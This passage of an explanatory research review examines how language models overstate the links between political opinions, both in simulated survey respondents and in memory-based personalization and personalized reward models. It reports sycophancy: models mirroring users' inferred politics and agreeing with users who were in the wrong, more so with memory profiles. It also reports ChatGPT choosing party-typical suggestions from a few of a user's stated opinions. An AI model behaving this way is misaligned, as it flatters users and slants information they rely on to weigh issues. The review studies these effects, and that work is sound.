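Researchers use the term "incongruous personas" for descriptions of people whose traits rarely occur together in surveys. A Democrat who opposes stricter gun laws would be a mild example. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that such personas can amplify the bias in a model's answers. Models that rely on typical answers should do badly with these people, because one part of the profile suggests opinions that another part contradicts.

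In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 models could predict the policy opinions of respondents to the CCES, the large American survey that Marble and Tyler also used. The models did better than random guessing, but they relied heavily on party on every issue and used other traits much less accurately. They did substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Companies often promote simulated respondents as a way to reach such small groups.

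The models' answers also depended on the order of the facts in a profile, although a real person's opinion does not depend on whether her age or her party is mentioned first. When Shor and colleagues changed only the order, the estimated level of public support could move by ten percentage points or more.

A party stereotype can mislead even when the profile is ordinary. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered questions about vaccines in 2022. Only 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. On a five-point scale, its average error was 1.6 points for Republicans and 0.6 points for Democrats. The other two models were also less accurate for Republicans, though by smaller margins. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast,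 predicted that nobody would disagree.

Adding more facts to a persona does not reliably make a model's answers more accurate. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on American data from the World Values Survey. Personas with several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match with real answers, and in many cases they made it significantly worse. The match hardly changed on most questions, and the declines were concentrated in a small number of questions and in groups with few respondents.

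### What the models get right

Ma and Powell (2025) reached much more favorable conclusions in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. Then, for every pair of statements, they told OpenAI's GPT-4o how a person had responded to the first and asked it to predict the response to the second, repeating this for all five possible responses to the first. They then calculated the correlation between the two attitudes that the model's predictions implied.

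GPT-4o's correlations closely followed the real ones. The two sets correlated at 0.77, and at 0.72 when Ma and Powell considered only pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings, so the model had learned more than which statements are similar in meaning. For example, people in this sample who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, a link that can't be inferred from the wording of the statements alone.

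But GPT-4o made the connections much too strong. The real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle of that range, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly because the model gave one best guess for each possible response. If those guesses rise steadily with the response, the two correlate at nearly 1, even if the rise is small.

Favorable results like this one are compatible with over-constraint, because a model can get the direction of the correlation between two opinions right but its strength wrong. The figure of 0.77 could come almost entirely from correct directions. If the real correlations followed a bell curve centered on zero, a model that got every direction right but treated all correlations as equally strong would score √(2/π), or about 0.80. An assistant with the same limitation would correctly infer that someone who opposes gun laws is more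 likely to oppose public childcare, but would greatly overestimate how much more likely.

Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict individual people's answers from three or eight of their other answers. It chose the exact response on the five-point scale 44% to 45% of the time when the known answers were about similar subjects and 40% to 42% of the time when they were about dissimilar ones, compared with 29% by chance. The result for dissimilar subjects is impressive, but the researchers had picked the dissimilar statements that best predicted the answer among real people, while an assistant has only what a user happens to mention.

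*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein, 2026) reports another favorable result. The study showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans and asked which life each would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. We would expect this from a model that gives typical answers. If 80% of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it will agree with a random person 80% of the time. Two random people will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), because each of them may be in the minority.

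### Simpler methods often do as well or better

Where survey data exist, designers can predict a user's opinions with ordinary statistical methods instead of relying on the associations between opinions that a language model has learned. These methods often match or beat the models.

| What researchers tried to predict | Statistical method | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans' attitudes (correlation with real answers) | 0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
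| Americans' responses to 64 statements (exact matches) | 44–50% | 40–45% |
| Chileans' choices between two proposals (correct choices) | 68% | 53–61% |

The first row is from Suchecki and Florès, who fitted a regression to the same profiles the models received. The second is from Ma and Powell, who used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The third is from Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, who predicted that each person would choose the proposal that was more popular overall. Huang and Lee's results were closer. A regression on the same six facts about each person agreed better with the real answers in four of six comparisons, with no clear difference in the other two.

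The comparison favors the statistical methods in one respect, because they learned from other people's answers to the questions they had to predict, while the language models had no such examples. Language models have the advantage of not needing these examples, since nobody will have surveyed voters in advance about every local childcare measure. But on questions that pollsters ask regularly, a company could combine survey results with a user's known opinions and get a guess whose uncertainty it can measure.

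### Attempts to loosen the bundle

Researchers have tried several ways to make simulated people less stereotyped. Some have raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. Others have told the model that real people often hold mixed views, or given the persona a backstory, such as a short life story told in the first person.

Bang and colleagues found that these remedies work mainly by adding noise. With Qwen, the remedies lowered the correlations between unrelated issues to roughly the human level or below, but they also made the simulated people's answers inconsistent. When real respondents took the same survey twice, ten days apart, they switched sides on an issue 8% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% for the simulated ones. Random error weakens correlations, as the dispute between Converse and Achen showed, so a simulated public can match the human correlations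 without the stable, idiosyncratic opinions behind them. When the researchers made the personas answer more consistently, the correlations between unrelated issues rose again to 1.6 to 1.9 times the human level.

Most of the remedies worked less well with Gemma. The personas stayed about as consistent as real people, but their opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.7 to 2 times as correlated as real people's.

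Bang and colleagues proposed instead giving each persona stable departures from its party on some subjects, along with a level of political engagement and a set of personal values. They might describe a liberal Democrat, for example, as noticeably more conservative on taxes than most people who share her politics. Personas with low engagement have such departures on about four subjects in five, those with medium engagement on about half, and those with high engagement on none.

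With Qwen, the new personas were 95% as consistent as real people, and their opinions on unrelated issues were only 1.1 times as correlated as real people's. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs came closest to the human pattern of correlations for both open models on all three surveys, though a second group of real people would come closer. More detail about a persona's ideology did not make up for leaving out where the persona departs from it. When the researchers replaced the deviations with a finer left-right score, the results with Gemma were never as good, and those with Qwen were as good only when the answers were much less consistent than people's.

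Most of the improvement came from the deviations. Tying them to engagement slightly worsened the match on the survey used to develop the method, but on the other two surveys it made the personas more consistent or their correlations more realistic. The assumption that highly engaged people never deviate is also doubtful, because Lauderdale and colleagues found that people who know a lot about politics are about as idiosyncratic as others.

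The method was less successful with GPT-6.1 Sol. That model applied each deviation to every question on a subject, so a persona with conservative views on taxes became conservative on all tax questions. In one of two comparisons, the simple instruction about mixed views worked better. The deviations also had no effect on subjects that the description did not name, so a model told that someone is unusual on taxes will still give her the standard opinions on everything else.

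Real information about a person can make a model less likely to exaggerate the influence of demographics. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) had 124 Americans complete a two-hour questionnaire about their lives, personalities and habits. Demographic similarity explained only about 1.5% of how similar two people's answers were, but models given only demographic facts often more than doubled the influence of demographic similarity. Adding personality traits, life stories and social habits nearly eliminated this exaggeration in GPT-4o, though the share of answers it got exactly right rose only from 35% to 40%. Personas with traits and life stories but no demographic facts did equally well.

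Clearer prompts can correct some mistakes without restoring individual differences. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave their models each person's position on a numbered left-right scale without saying which end was left. In Chile, the left-right divisions one model produced across proposals had a correlation of about −0.45 with the real ones, meaning they tended to be reversed. Labeling the ends of the scale raised the correlation to about 0.40. But the model agreed with real people's choices only 4 percentage points more often, and its simulated Chileans became even more alike.

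Huang and Lee found that changing a prompt can also improve one result while worsening another. On one vaccine question, a more formal style made Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers match individual people's answers better but made the overall distribution of answers less realistic. A designer who checks only one of these measures could easily choose a prompt that does worse on the other.

### Simulating a respondent and advising a user

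Random variation that makes a simulated public more realistic can make guesses about a real user less accurate. In the invented example, a model could reproduce the true correlation of 0.4 by having a random 70% of gun-law opponents oppose public childcare and the other 30% favor it. But it would be right about real opponents only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if it always gave the more likely answer. Similarly, the deviations that Bang and colleagues invented make a population more lifelike but don't identify the issues on which a particular user is unusual.

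An assistant does not have to choose between these two strategies, because it does not need to answer as the user. It can assume a 70% chance that she opposes childcare and write an answer that would also be useful if she favors it. A model that fills in a survey must choose one option each time, which turns a moderate probability into a definite opinion.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use in how the model is prompted. A persona prompt lists a person's traits and instructs the model to answer as that person. A user who asks about a ballot measure gives no such instruction, and she may have made her remark about guns weeks earlier. Over-constraint is evidence of what a model would guess if asked, not of how often an assistant acts on such a guess. A model could greatly overestimate how many opponents of gun laws reject public childcare and still summarize the measure fairly, because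 a fair summary doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

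## What assistants infer from conversations and memory, and what they do with it

A model's tendency to exaggerate how opinions go together affects a user only if a product stores the opinions she expressed, treats them as relevant weeks later and adds them to her new question. ChatGPT's answers can then change on subjects the user never mentioned. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small studies of models that OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

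### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose the user in the running example, while planning a hunting trip, tells ChatGPT that she opposes stricter gun laws. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may save such a detail as a separate memory, add it to a summary that it keeps updating, or find it later in the old chat. It keeps only some details. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, calls the stored memories "the system's edited version" of what is worth carrying forward.

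When she asks about the childcare measure, ChatGPT doesn't search her history automatically, but looks for context when this seems likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives an example where the connection is obvious: someone who once said they liked Thai food now asks what to have for lunch. Her remark about guns is relevant to childcare only if opinions on the two subjects go together, so the bundle assumption can affect what the system retrieves before the model writes an answer.

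Memory can also shape web searches. OpenAI's example is a restaurant search that accounts for the user's location or diet. If ChatGPT used political opinions in the same way, it could find different articles about the childcare measure for different users, and even a fair summary of those articles would lean to one side.

Claude leaves politics out of its memory by default, but OpenAI has no separate rule for politics on its memory page and warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information the user shares. In April 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to, but OpenAI's current page does not include that commitment.

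A user who regrets a remark may have to delete several copies of it. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original. The summary she can inspect may also omit details that ChatGPT can still use. But when ChatGPT lists the sources behind an answer, she can sometimes mark one as not relevant. This control suits a user who doesn't mind ChatGPT storing her opinion on guns but objects to its use in an answer about childcare.

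### Four opinions and eight other questions

Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model infers something about a user's background from what she writes and adapts its answers to it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT does this with political opinions.

The researchers opened three new ChatGPT accounts and invented two personas. The Republican persona put gun rights before gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, and was concerned about vaccination. The Democratic persona took the opposite side on all four. Neither description mentioned a party. The researchers gave ChatGPT each set of opinions in two ways, through custom instructions and through memory, and compared the answers with those from a neutral condition that used neither.

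Getting ChatGPT to save the opinions to memory was surprisingly hard. Repeating the statements up to ten times had no effect, so the researchers began arguing for them in conversation. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights after eight prompts, then saved its support for DEI programs and gun control at the first mention. With the Republican persona, 11 prompts in favor of gun rights had no effect, but ChatGPT saved the same opinion immediately after a conversation about abortion. It answered this persona's objections to DEI programs and vaccination with counterarguments, and saved the objections only when the researchers told it to remember them, after 20 prompts about DEI programs and 10 about vaccination.

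Because each persona had only one account, the difference between the parties may be due to chance or to the order of the conversations. But the episode shows that a user profile can include some of the opinions a person has expressed and leave out others.

The researchers then asked eight questions, each in a new chat. The answers differed most on three of them, all open-ended. The table summarizes what ChatGPT suggested when the opinions were in its custom instructions.

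| Question | Republican persona | Democratic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Three things to improve America | Civic education and school choice; border security and immigration reform; government accountability, including term limits | Fairer school funding; electoral reform, including automatic voter registration; clean energy and climate action |
| Three biggest problems in the world | Conflict between countries; economic inequality and instability; disruptive technology and misinformation | Climate change; global inequality; authoritarianism |
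| Three things to improve the world | Strong families and local communities; innovation without overregulation; national sovereignty and secure borders | Universal education; climate action; peace and human rights |

Some of these suggestions are close to what the personas had said. For example, ChatGPT's answer to the Republican persona about improving the world mentioned "informed consent", which the researchers traced to the persona's concern about vaccination. But neither persona had said anything about borders, term limits or clean energy. ChatGPT could have linked these topics to guns, abortion, DEI programs and vaccines only through something like a party's bundle of positions.

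The other questions produced smaller differences. The answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone, and the choice of news stories followed no political pattern. Every answer on voter registration called it necessary, but only the Republican persona's answers left out problems with the current system. On immigration and national identity, the Republican persona's custom-instruction answer mentioned possible pressure on wages and public services. If assistants handle the childcare question similarly, they would probably describe the measure's contents the same way to everyone but might include different arguments.

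The researchers also measured what share of all the different words in a pair of answers appeared in both. The Republican and Democratic personas' memory-based answers shared 24% of their words on average. The Republican persona's memory-based and custom-instruction answers shared 23%, even though they came from the same four opinions. For this persona, changing how ChatGPT received the opinions altered the wording about as much as changing the party did. The Democratic persona's two sets of answers were more alike, at 30%. The neutral answers were closer to the Democratic persona's (31% to 32%) than to the Republican persona's (25% to 26%), which the researchers link to earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left.

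Word overlap is a crude measure, since two answers can make the same recommendation in different words. Because the results are so mixed, the case for political tailoring depends mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers. For six of the eight questions, they had only one answer per condition, so they could not tell how much ChatGPT's answers would have varied within the same condition. They also tested only GPT-4o. ChatGPT formatted some answers differently in the account with the Republican persona's memories, perhaps because that account had not yet received an update.

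The study left out the users who matter most for the bundle assumption, those with mixed views. Each persona took its party's side on all four issues, so the study cannot show how ChatGPT would respond to someone who supports both gun rights and legal abortion. ChatGPT might stop guessing her politics, or it might rely on whichever opinion seemed closest to the question. The study also did not test what ChatGPT does with only one remark, like the one in the running example. By the earlier estimate for the average American, even four known opinions give only about a 60% chance of guessing a fifth correctly, which is a weak reason to recommend border security to someone who has never mentioned it.

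### Two weeks of real conversations

Real users seldom state four party-typical opinions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, therefore had 38 US college students spend two weeks asking a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects such as coursework, cooking, travel and personal finance.

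The researchers then gave each student's conversations to two models, asked them to describe the student's political views, and had the student rate the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4's description was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%. The models declined to guess far more often about politics than about personality, probably because everyday queries reveal less about politics.

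Some of this accuracy may come from descriptions that would fit many students. Of the 38 participants, 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal and 10 called themselves moderate, so a vague description of a center-left student would have seemed somewhat accurate to many of them. Asking participants to also rate a description of someone else would help show how much of the accuracy was specific to each individual.

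The main test measured perspective sycophancy, which occurs when the framing of an answer mirrors the user's viewpoint too closely. The models explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including taxes, immigration and abortion. For each subject, a student saw two explanations from the same model, one written with access to her conversations and one without. She rated how similar each was to her political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

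Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. Across all the students, the estimated change on a three-point scale was 0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini, and either could easily be due to chance. But the explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views accurately. Scores were moderately higher when the inference was very accurate than when the model made none, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

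A wrong guess could still change the answer. If a model mistook a conservative student for a liberal and slanted its explanation accordingly, she would rate it as further from her views, which would lower the study's measure of sycophancy. The students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Some of those differences may reflect answers tailored to the wrong politics, but others are probably ordinary variation between two answers from the same model.

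Developers usually treat accuracy as the goal of personalization, but Jain and colleagues' findings suggest that a system that gets better at guessing its users' politics will also mirror them more, unless the developer prevents it. Mirroring may even be harder to notice than a wrong guess, because a user who gets an answer that fits her views has little reason to ask what it left out, whereas she would probably object to an answer written for the other side.

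How much harm this does depends on the task. Jain and colleagues point out that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgment. They prompted the model for a single policy, so it had to choose one, and a choice that suits the user may be no worse than any other. Mirroring would do more harm to the user who wants help weighing both sides of the ballot measure, but her request also leaves less room for it. The study did not test whether the tailored explanations changed anyone's opinions.

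### Memory profiles and agreement

In the political test, the models had access to the students' full conversations. Commercial assistants often work from a condensed profile instead, and another part of the study suggests that using a profile can make a large difference. The researchers asked five models for advice on versions of ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each original conflict, readers had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers counted how often the models gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong, which they call agreement sycophancy.

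| Model | Without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile affected the first three models much more than the conversations it came from. The profile added no information about the user, but it came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. Conversations unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

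These figures can't be applied directly to politics, because a model could tell a user that she behaved well toward her roommate without framing a tax policy to suit her, or the reverse. But if profiles strengthen political mirroring as much as they strengthened agreement in the first three models, the political test underestimates how much an assistant with memory would mirror its users' politics. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant effect from either kind of context, so developers may be able to fix the problem.

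### Links that users missed and links they rejected

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties checked a model's inferences about their values one at a time, which shows specific errors that an overall accuracy rating does not. The participants chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. A language model then used the chats to predict each participant's answers to a 57-question survey of personal values, which the participants had already taken, and gave its reasons.

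The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 17% and 44%, and always predicting a popular answer would probably do better than random guessing. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought their own survey answers represented their values better, and five preferred the model's.

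Some participants thought the model had missed obvious connections. One had talked about meditation and expected the model to infer that he cared about nature. He gave himself a 6 for this, the top score, but the model gave him a 2. Others objected to connections the model had made. One rated the importance of being wealthy at 5, while the model put it at 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He found the link "super forced".

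A developer cannot fix both kinds of error by making the model bolder or more cautious. A bolder model might have connected meditation with nature, but it would probably also have drawn more conclusions from what people ate for lunch. The missing link was obvious only to someone who already knew this participant, since other people who meditate may have no particular interest in nature. Similarly, in politics, a user whose distrust of government explains her views on both gun laws and childcare may be surprised when an assistant fails to connect them, but another user will resent the connection.

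The model also treated a user's silence on a subject as evidence that he didn't care about it. One participant rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5, but the model rated it at 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, ChatGPT seems to have filled such gaps with a party's positions instead. If a user has never mentioned childcare, an assistant can't safely conclude either that he shares a party's position on it or that he doesn't care about it.

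After reading the model's explanation, the same participant began to doubt his answer and said that he really didn't think about his country's security. He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have led him to deny a value he holds. Yun and colleagues warn about the second possibility. That risk complicates the usual remedy of letting users see and correct what a system has inferred, since some may defer to the system.

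Another participant hesitated over the same survey question because "secure and stable" sounded to her like something one party's supporters might say. She asked, "Do I sound like a Republican if I say I want that?" A model that has learned the same association from text could infer a person's party from an ordinary wish for stability.

Of the 20 participants, 18 agreed that a map of topics drawn from their chats was accurate, and 17 were concerned about companies using such methods to profile people's values. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' own networks, so these proportions may not hold for other users. The survey also measured general values rather than policy positions.

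### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Guidelines, such as the one against swearing, rank lowest, and a model may set them aside because of context, including the user's history. User-level defaults rank one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them. Personalization may never override anything ranked above a guideline.

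The levels matter for political questions. According to the list of sections in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version placed the rule "Assume an objective point of view" at the user level. If the rule still has that status, a stored remark about guns cannot justify a slanted answer about childcare, but an explicit request for a conservative argument can. The same list includes a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

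A label in a user's custom instructions is harder to classify. "Always argue from a libertarian point of view" is an instruction, but "I'm a libertarian" only describes the user. She may want libertarian answers, or she may have mentioned it so that the assistant would skip the basics of libertarian thought. An assistant that treats the description as an instruction is making another guess about what she wants.

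The rule is also easier to apply to a biased sentence than to a biased selection. A reasonable person could make any of the suggestions in the table from Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, and ChatGPT could present them all in neutral language. The bias is in which three suggestions each persona received. Similarly, an assistant could give a user three accurate arguments against a childcare measure and one accurate argument for it without any single sentence breaking the rule.

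The Model Spec tells models to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. This general principle could also cover a guess about someone's politics, but a summary slanted by that guess is much harder to notice than missing files.

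OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mostly concern teenagers, but they also cover matters such as how to handle false premises. None of the listed changes is about political opinions or personalization.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and one part of their training works against the rule on objectivity. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports OpenAI's admission that the people who rate answers for preference training tend to favor ones that match their own political views. A model can therefore learn to tailor its answers to the user even if nobody wants it to, and a user profile gives it more information to do this with.

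ChatGPT has changed a good deal since the experiments. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini from it in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that three months later ChatGPT got a new default model with more personalization, at first for some paying users. The best evidence on recent versions is the Princeton test mentioned at the start, in which answers written with access to memory leaned only slightly toward the user's side. That small average could reflect a small shift for everyone or a large one for the few users whose politics are clear from their chats. The second possibility is worth checking because the mirroring in Jain and colleagues' study was strongest for the students whose views the models had understood best.

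## The structure built into pluralistic alignment methods

A company that wants its assistant to serve people with differing values has to decide what the system may infer about one person from other people. That decision can build in the assumption that preferences come in bundles before anyone writes a rule about politics. If a system describes each user with two numbers, a remark about guns will change its prediction of her views on childcare, because it uses the same two numbers to predict both. Keeping a separate record for each topic can avoid this, but then the system has to learn about childcare from the user herself.

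### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, and is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model can answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

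Overton pluralism needs no assumption about the user, because the assistant would present the arguments for and against the childcare measure in the same way to everyone. The hard part is deciding which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined Overton window produces false balance. The assistant can still introduce ideological bundles through how it presents the arguments. Offering "the conservative view" and "the liberal view" of the measure implies that each camp has a single view, although Groenendyk and colleagues found that conservatives did not agree on what their side expects on childcare spending.

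The risk of bundling preferences also depends on how developers build a pluralistic model. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier system combined contributions from several community-specific models, while the newer method trains one small model to give several perspectives. If a designer defined the communities in the earlier system by political party, each model would contribute its party's views as a bundle.

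Whether steering needs the bundle assumption depends on the perspective the model is steered toward. If a user asks for the case against the childcare measure, the user has named a position on that issue, so the model doesn't have to infer one. If the system steers toward "conservative" instead, the model has to infer what a conservative thinks about childcare. Sorensen and colleagues caution that broadly defined attributes can stereotype people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that personalization is a form of steering toward one user's perspective, so most of the methods below aim at steering.

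Distributional pluralism doesn't require assuming that preferences come in bundles, as long as the developer checks each question separately. If 64% of a population favors public childcare, the model should favor it in 64 of 100 runs. But a model can pass this check on both guns and childcare and still greatly overstate how closely opinions on the two are linked. Bang and colleagues found this kind of error in simulated surveys even after correcting the totals for each question. Distributional pluralism also suits surveys better than advice, because a user who wants help with a ballot measure gains nothing from an answer drawn at random in proportion to public opinion.

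### How a personalized reward model scores a response

An ordinary reward model learns to score responses the same way for everyone, while a personalized one gives each user her own scores but builds them from shared parts. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the personalized kind.

A language model first turns a request and a possible response into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in their experiments. A table that all users share then condenses this list into a few features. Each user has one weight per feature, which records how much she likes or dislikes it. Her score for the response is the sum of the products:

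*score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …*

To predict her choice between responses A and B, the system compares their scores:

*chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

The system is trained on pairs of responses and the one each person chose. Training adjusts the features and the weights together to make those choices as likely as possible. When a new user arrives, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only her weights. It can start from a handful of her choices because it assumes that her tastes are a mixture of patterns already present in other people.

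*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists a family of methods with this structure. In the experiments of *One Adapts to Any* (2026), each user is a weighted mixture of just two scoring functions. *FaST* (2025) discovers the features in advance and then learns only each user's weights. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), each feature can represent a criterion that people use, but nobody has to put that criterion into words. This is convenient for training, but it also means a feature could follow the left-right scale without anyone having named it.

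A method assumes bundles when one feature represents a political direction that several issues share. Many features have nothing to do with politics. If the two features were length and formality, a user's preference about guns would not affect the prediction of their preference about childcare.

### The running user in two dimensions

Suppose the first feature measures how strongly a response argues for a smaller government role in the economy, and the second measures how strongly it takes the conservative side on cultural questions. The table uses invented numbers to show how two opposing responses on each issue differ.

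| Choice | Economic difference | Cultural difference |
|---|---|---|
| Against stricter gun laws instead of for them | 1 | 2 |
| Against public childcare instead of for it | 2 | 1 |
| For lower taxes instead of higher ones | 2 | 0 |
| Against legal abortion instead of for it | 0 | 2 |

The user's weights start at zero, so the system gives her a 50% chance of choosing either response on every issue. Then she picks the response that argues against stricter gun laws. Training moves her weights in the direction of the difference between the two responses, say to 0.2 and 0.4. On guns, the lead is now (0.2 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.0, so the system gives her a 73% chance of making the same choice again.

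On childcare, the lead is (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.8, which gives a 69% chance that she prefers the argument against public childcare. Her one expressed preference has changed four predictions, including this one. The system also now gives her a 60% chance of wanting lower taxes and a 69% chance of opposing legal abortion.

How far a prediction moves depends on the overlap between the two issues' rows in the table, which is the sum of the products of their entries. Guns and childcare have an overlap of (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, and guns has an overlap with itself of (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5. The lead on childcare therefore moves four-fifths as far as the lead on guns, and it would stay still only if the overlap were zero. With two features, no more than two issues can have zero overlap with each other (here, taxes and abortion), so any further political issue has to move with at least one of them.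 This forced movement is the bundle assumption in mathematical form, and it is unavoidable in a system with a few features and dozens of issues.

Four-fifths is also far too much for the average American. In the earlier calculation from the variance decomposition, the correlation between one answer and a person's stable preference was 0.76 on the same issue and 0.19 on another. A typical prediction about another issue should therefore move only about a quarter as far as a prediction about the same issue.

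Now suppose the user says that she supports the childcare measure, perhaps because she works nights. Two weights can accommodate this. With an economic weight of −1 and a cultural weight of 1, the system gives her a 73% chance of opposing gun laws and a 73% chance of favoring public childcare, so it fits both of her choices. But these weights also give her an 88% chance of wanting higher taxes and an 88% chance of opposing legal abortion. The system has replaced a conservative bundle with a populist one. It cannot record that she simply likes this measure. (LoRe itself allows only positive weights that add up to 1, so it needs separate features for opposite tastes.)

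### A term for exceptions

A designer can let the user depart from the pattern by adding a number that belongs to one user and one topic:

*score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + (exception × side)*

Here *side* is 1 for a response against the childcare measure and −1 for one in favor of it. The system leaves her weights at 0.2 and 0.4 and learns an exception of −0.9 for childcare. The lead of the argument against the childcare measure changes from 0.8 to 0.8 − (0.9 × 2) = −1.0, which gives a 73% chance that she favors the measure. The prediction on taxes stays at 60% because the exception applies only to childcare.

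The exception plays the same role as the stable personal deviation in Lauderdale and colleagues' model of survey answers. It also matters before the user has mentioned childcare, because the system has no information about her exception then and should not assume it is zero. If exceptions in the population have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, accounting for this uncertainty lowers the chance that she prefers the argument against childcare from 69% to about 62%.

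Exceptions make learning slower because the system needs evidence from the user on each topic. Other people's choices can show how large exceptions usually are, but not the direction of a particular user's exception. A designer would also want to keep an exception small until the user had confirmed it, since otherwise one careless click could create a firm opinion in her profile.

### What each method assumes people share

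Personalized reward models are one of several ways to represent a user. The methods differ in what information they use from other people, and therefore in how a user's remark about guns can affect an answer about childcare.

| Method | What people share | How the remark about guns can affect childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Group or demographic conditioning | One set of views per group | Only if the system uses it to infer her group |
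| Clusters | One set of views per cluster | It can move her to another cluster and change every prediction |
| Low-dimensional user weights | A few features | It shifts every prediction that uses the same features |
| Written value profile | A language model's idea of what a value implies | It carries over if the profile turns it into something general, such as "distrusts government" |
| Individual statements | The associations a language model learned from text | It carries over as far as those associations do |

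Even the last method, which gives the model the user's own statements and imposes no categories, relies on the model to infer how those statements relate to the new question. Language models tend to overestimate the strength of such connections.

### Demographics, statements and similar people

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, work, politics and morality. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the answers of about 93,000 participants into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". They then gave language models some of a person's statements and asked them to predict 39 others. The table shows the models' accuracy for 800 people when the answer options were broad.

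| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, random choice | 45% |
| None, GPT-4o's own guess | 55% |
| Demographics only, GPT-4o | 60% |
| 50 statements, GPT-4o | 61% |
| 200 statements, GPT-4o | 63% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| Answers of the most similar participants | 74% |
| 200 statements, small model trained on other participants | 75% |

GPT-4o did better with 200 statements than with demographics alone, but still fell short of the baseline. The two best methods had learned from other participants which answers go together, and they beat the baseline by 9 or 10 points. People's values therefore have a good deal of shared structure.

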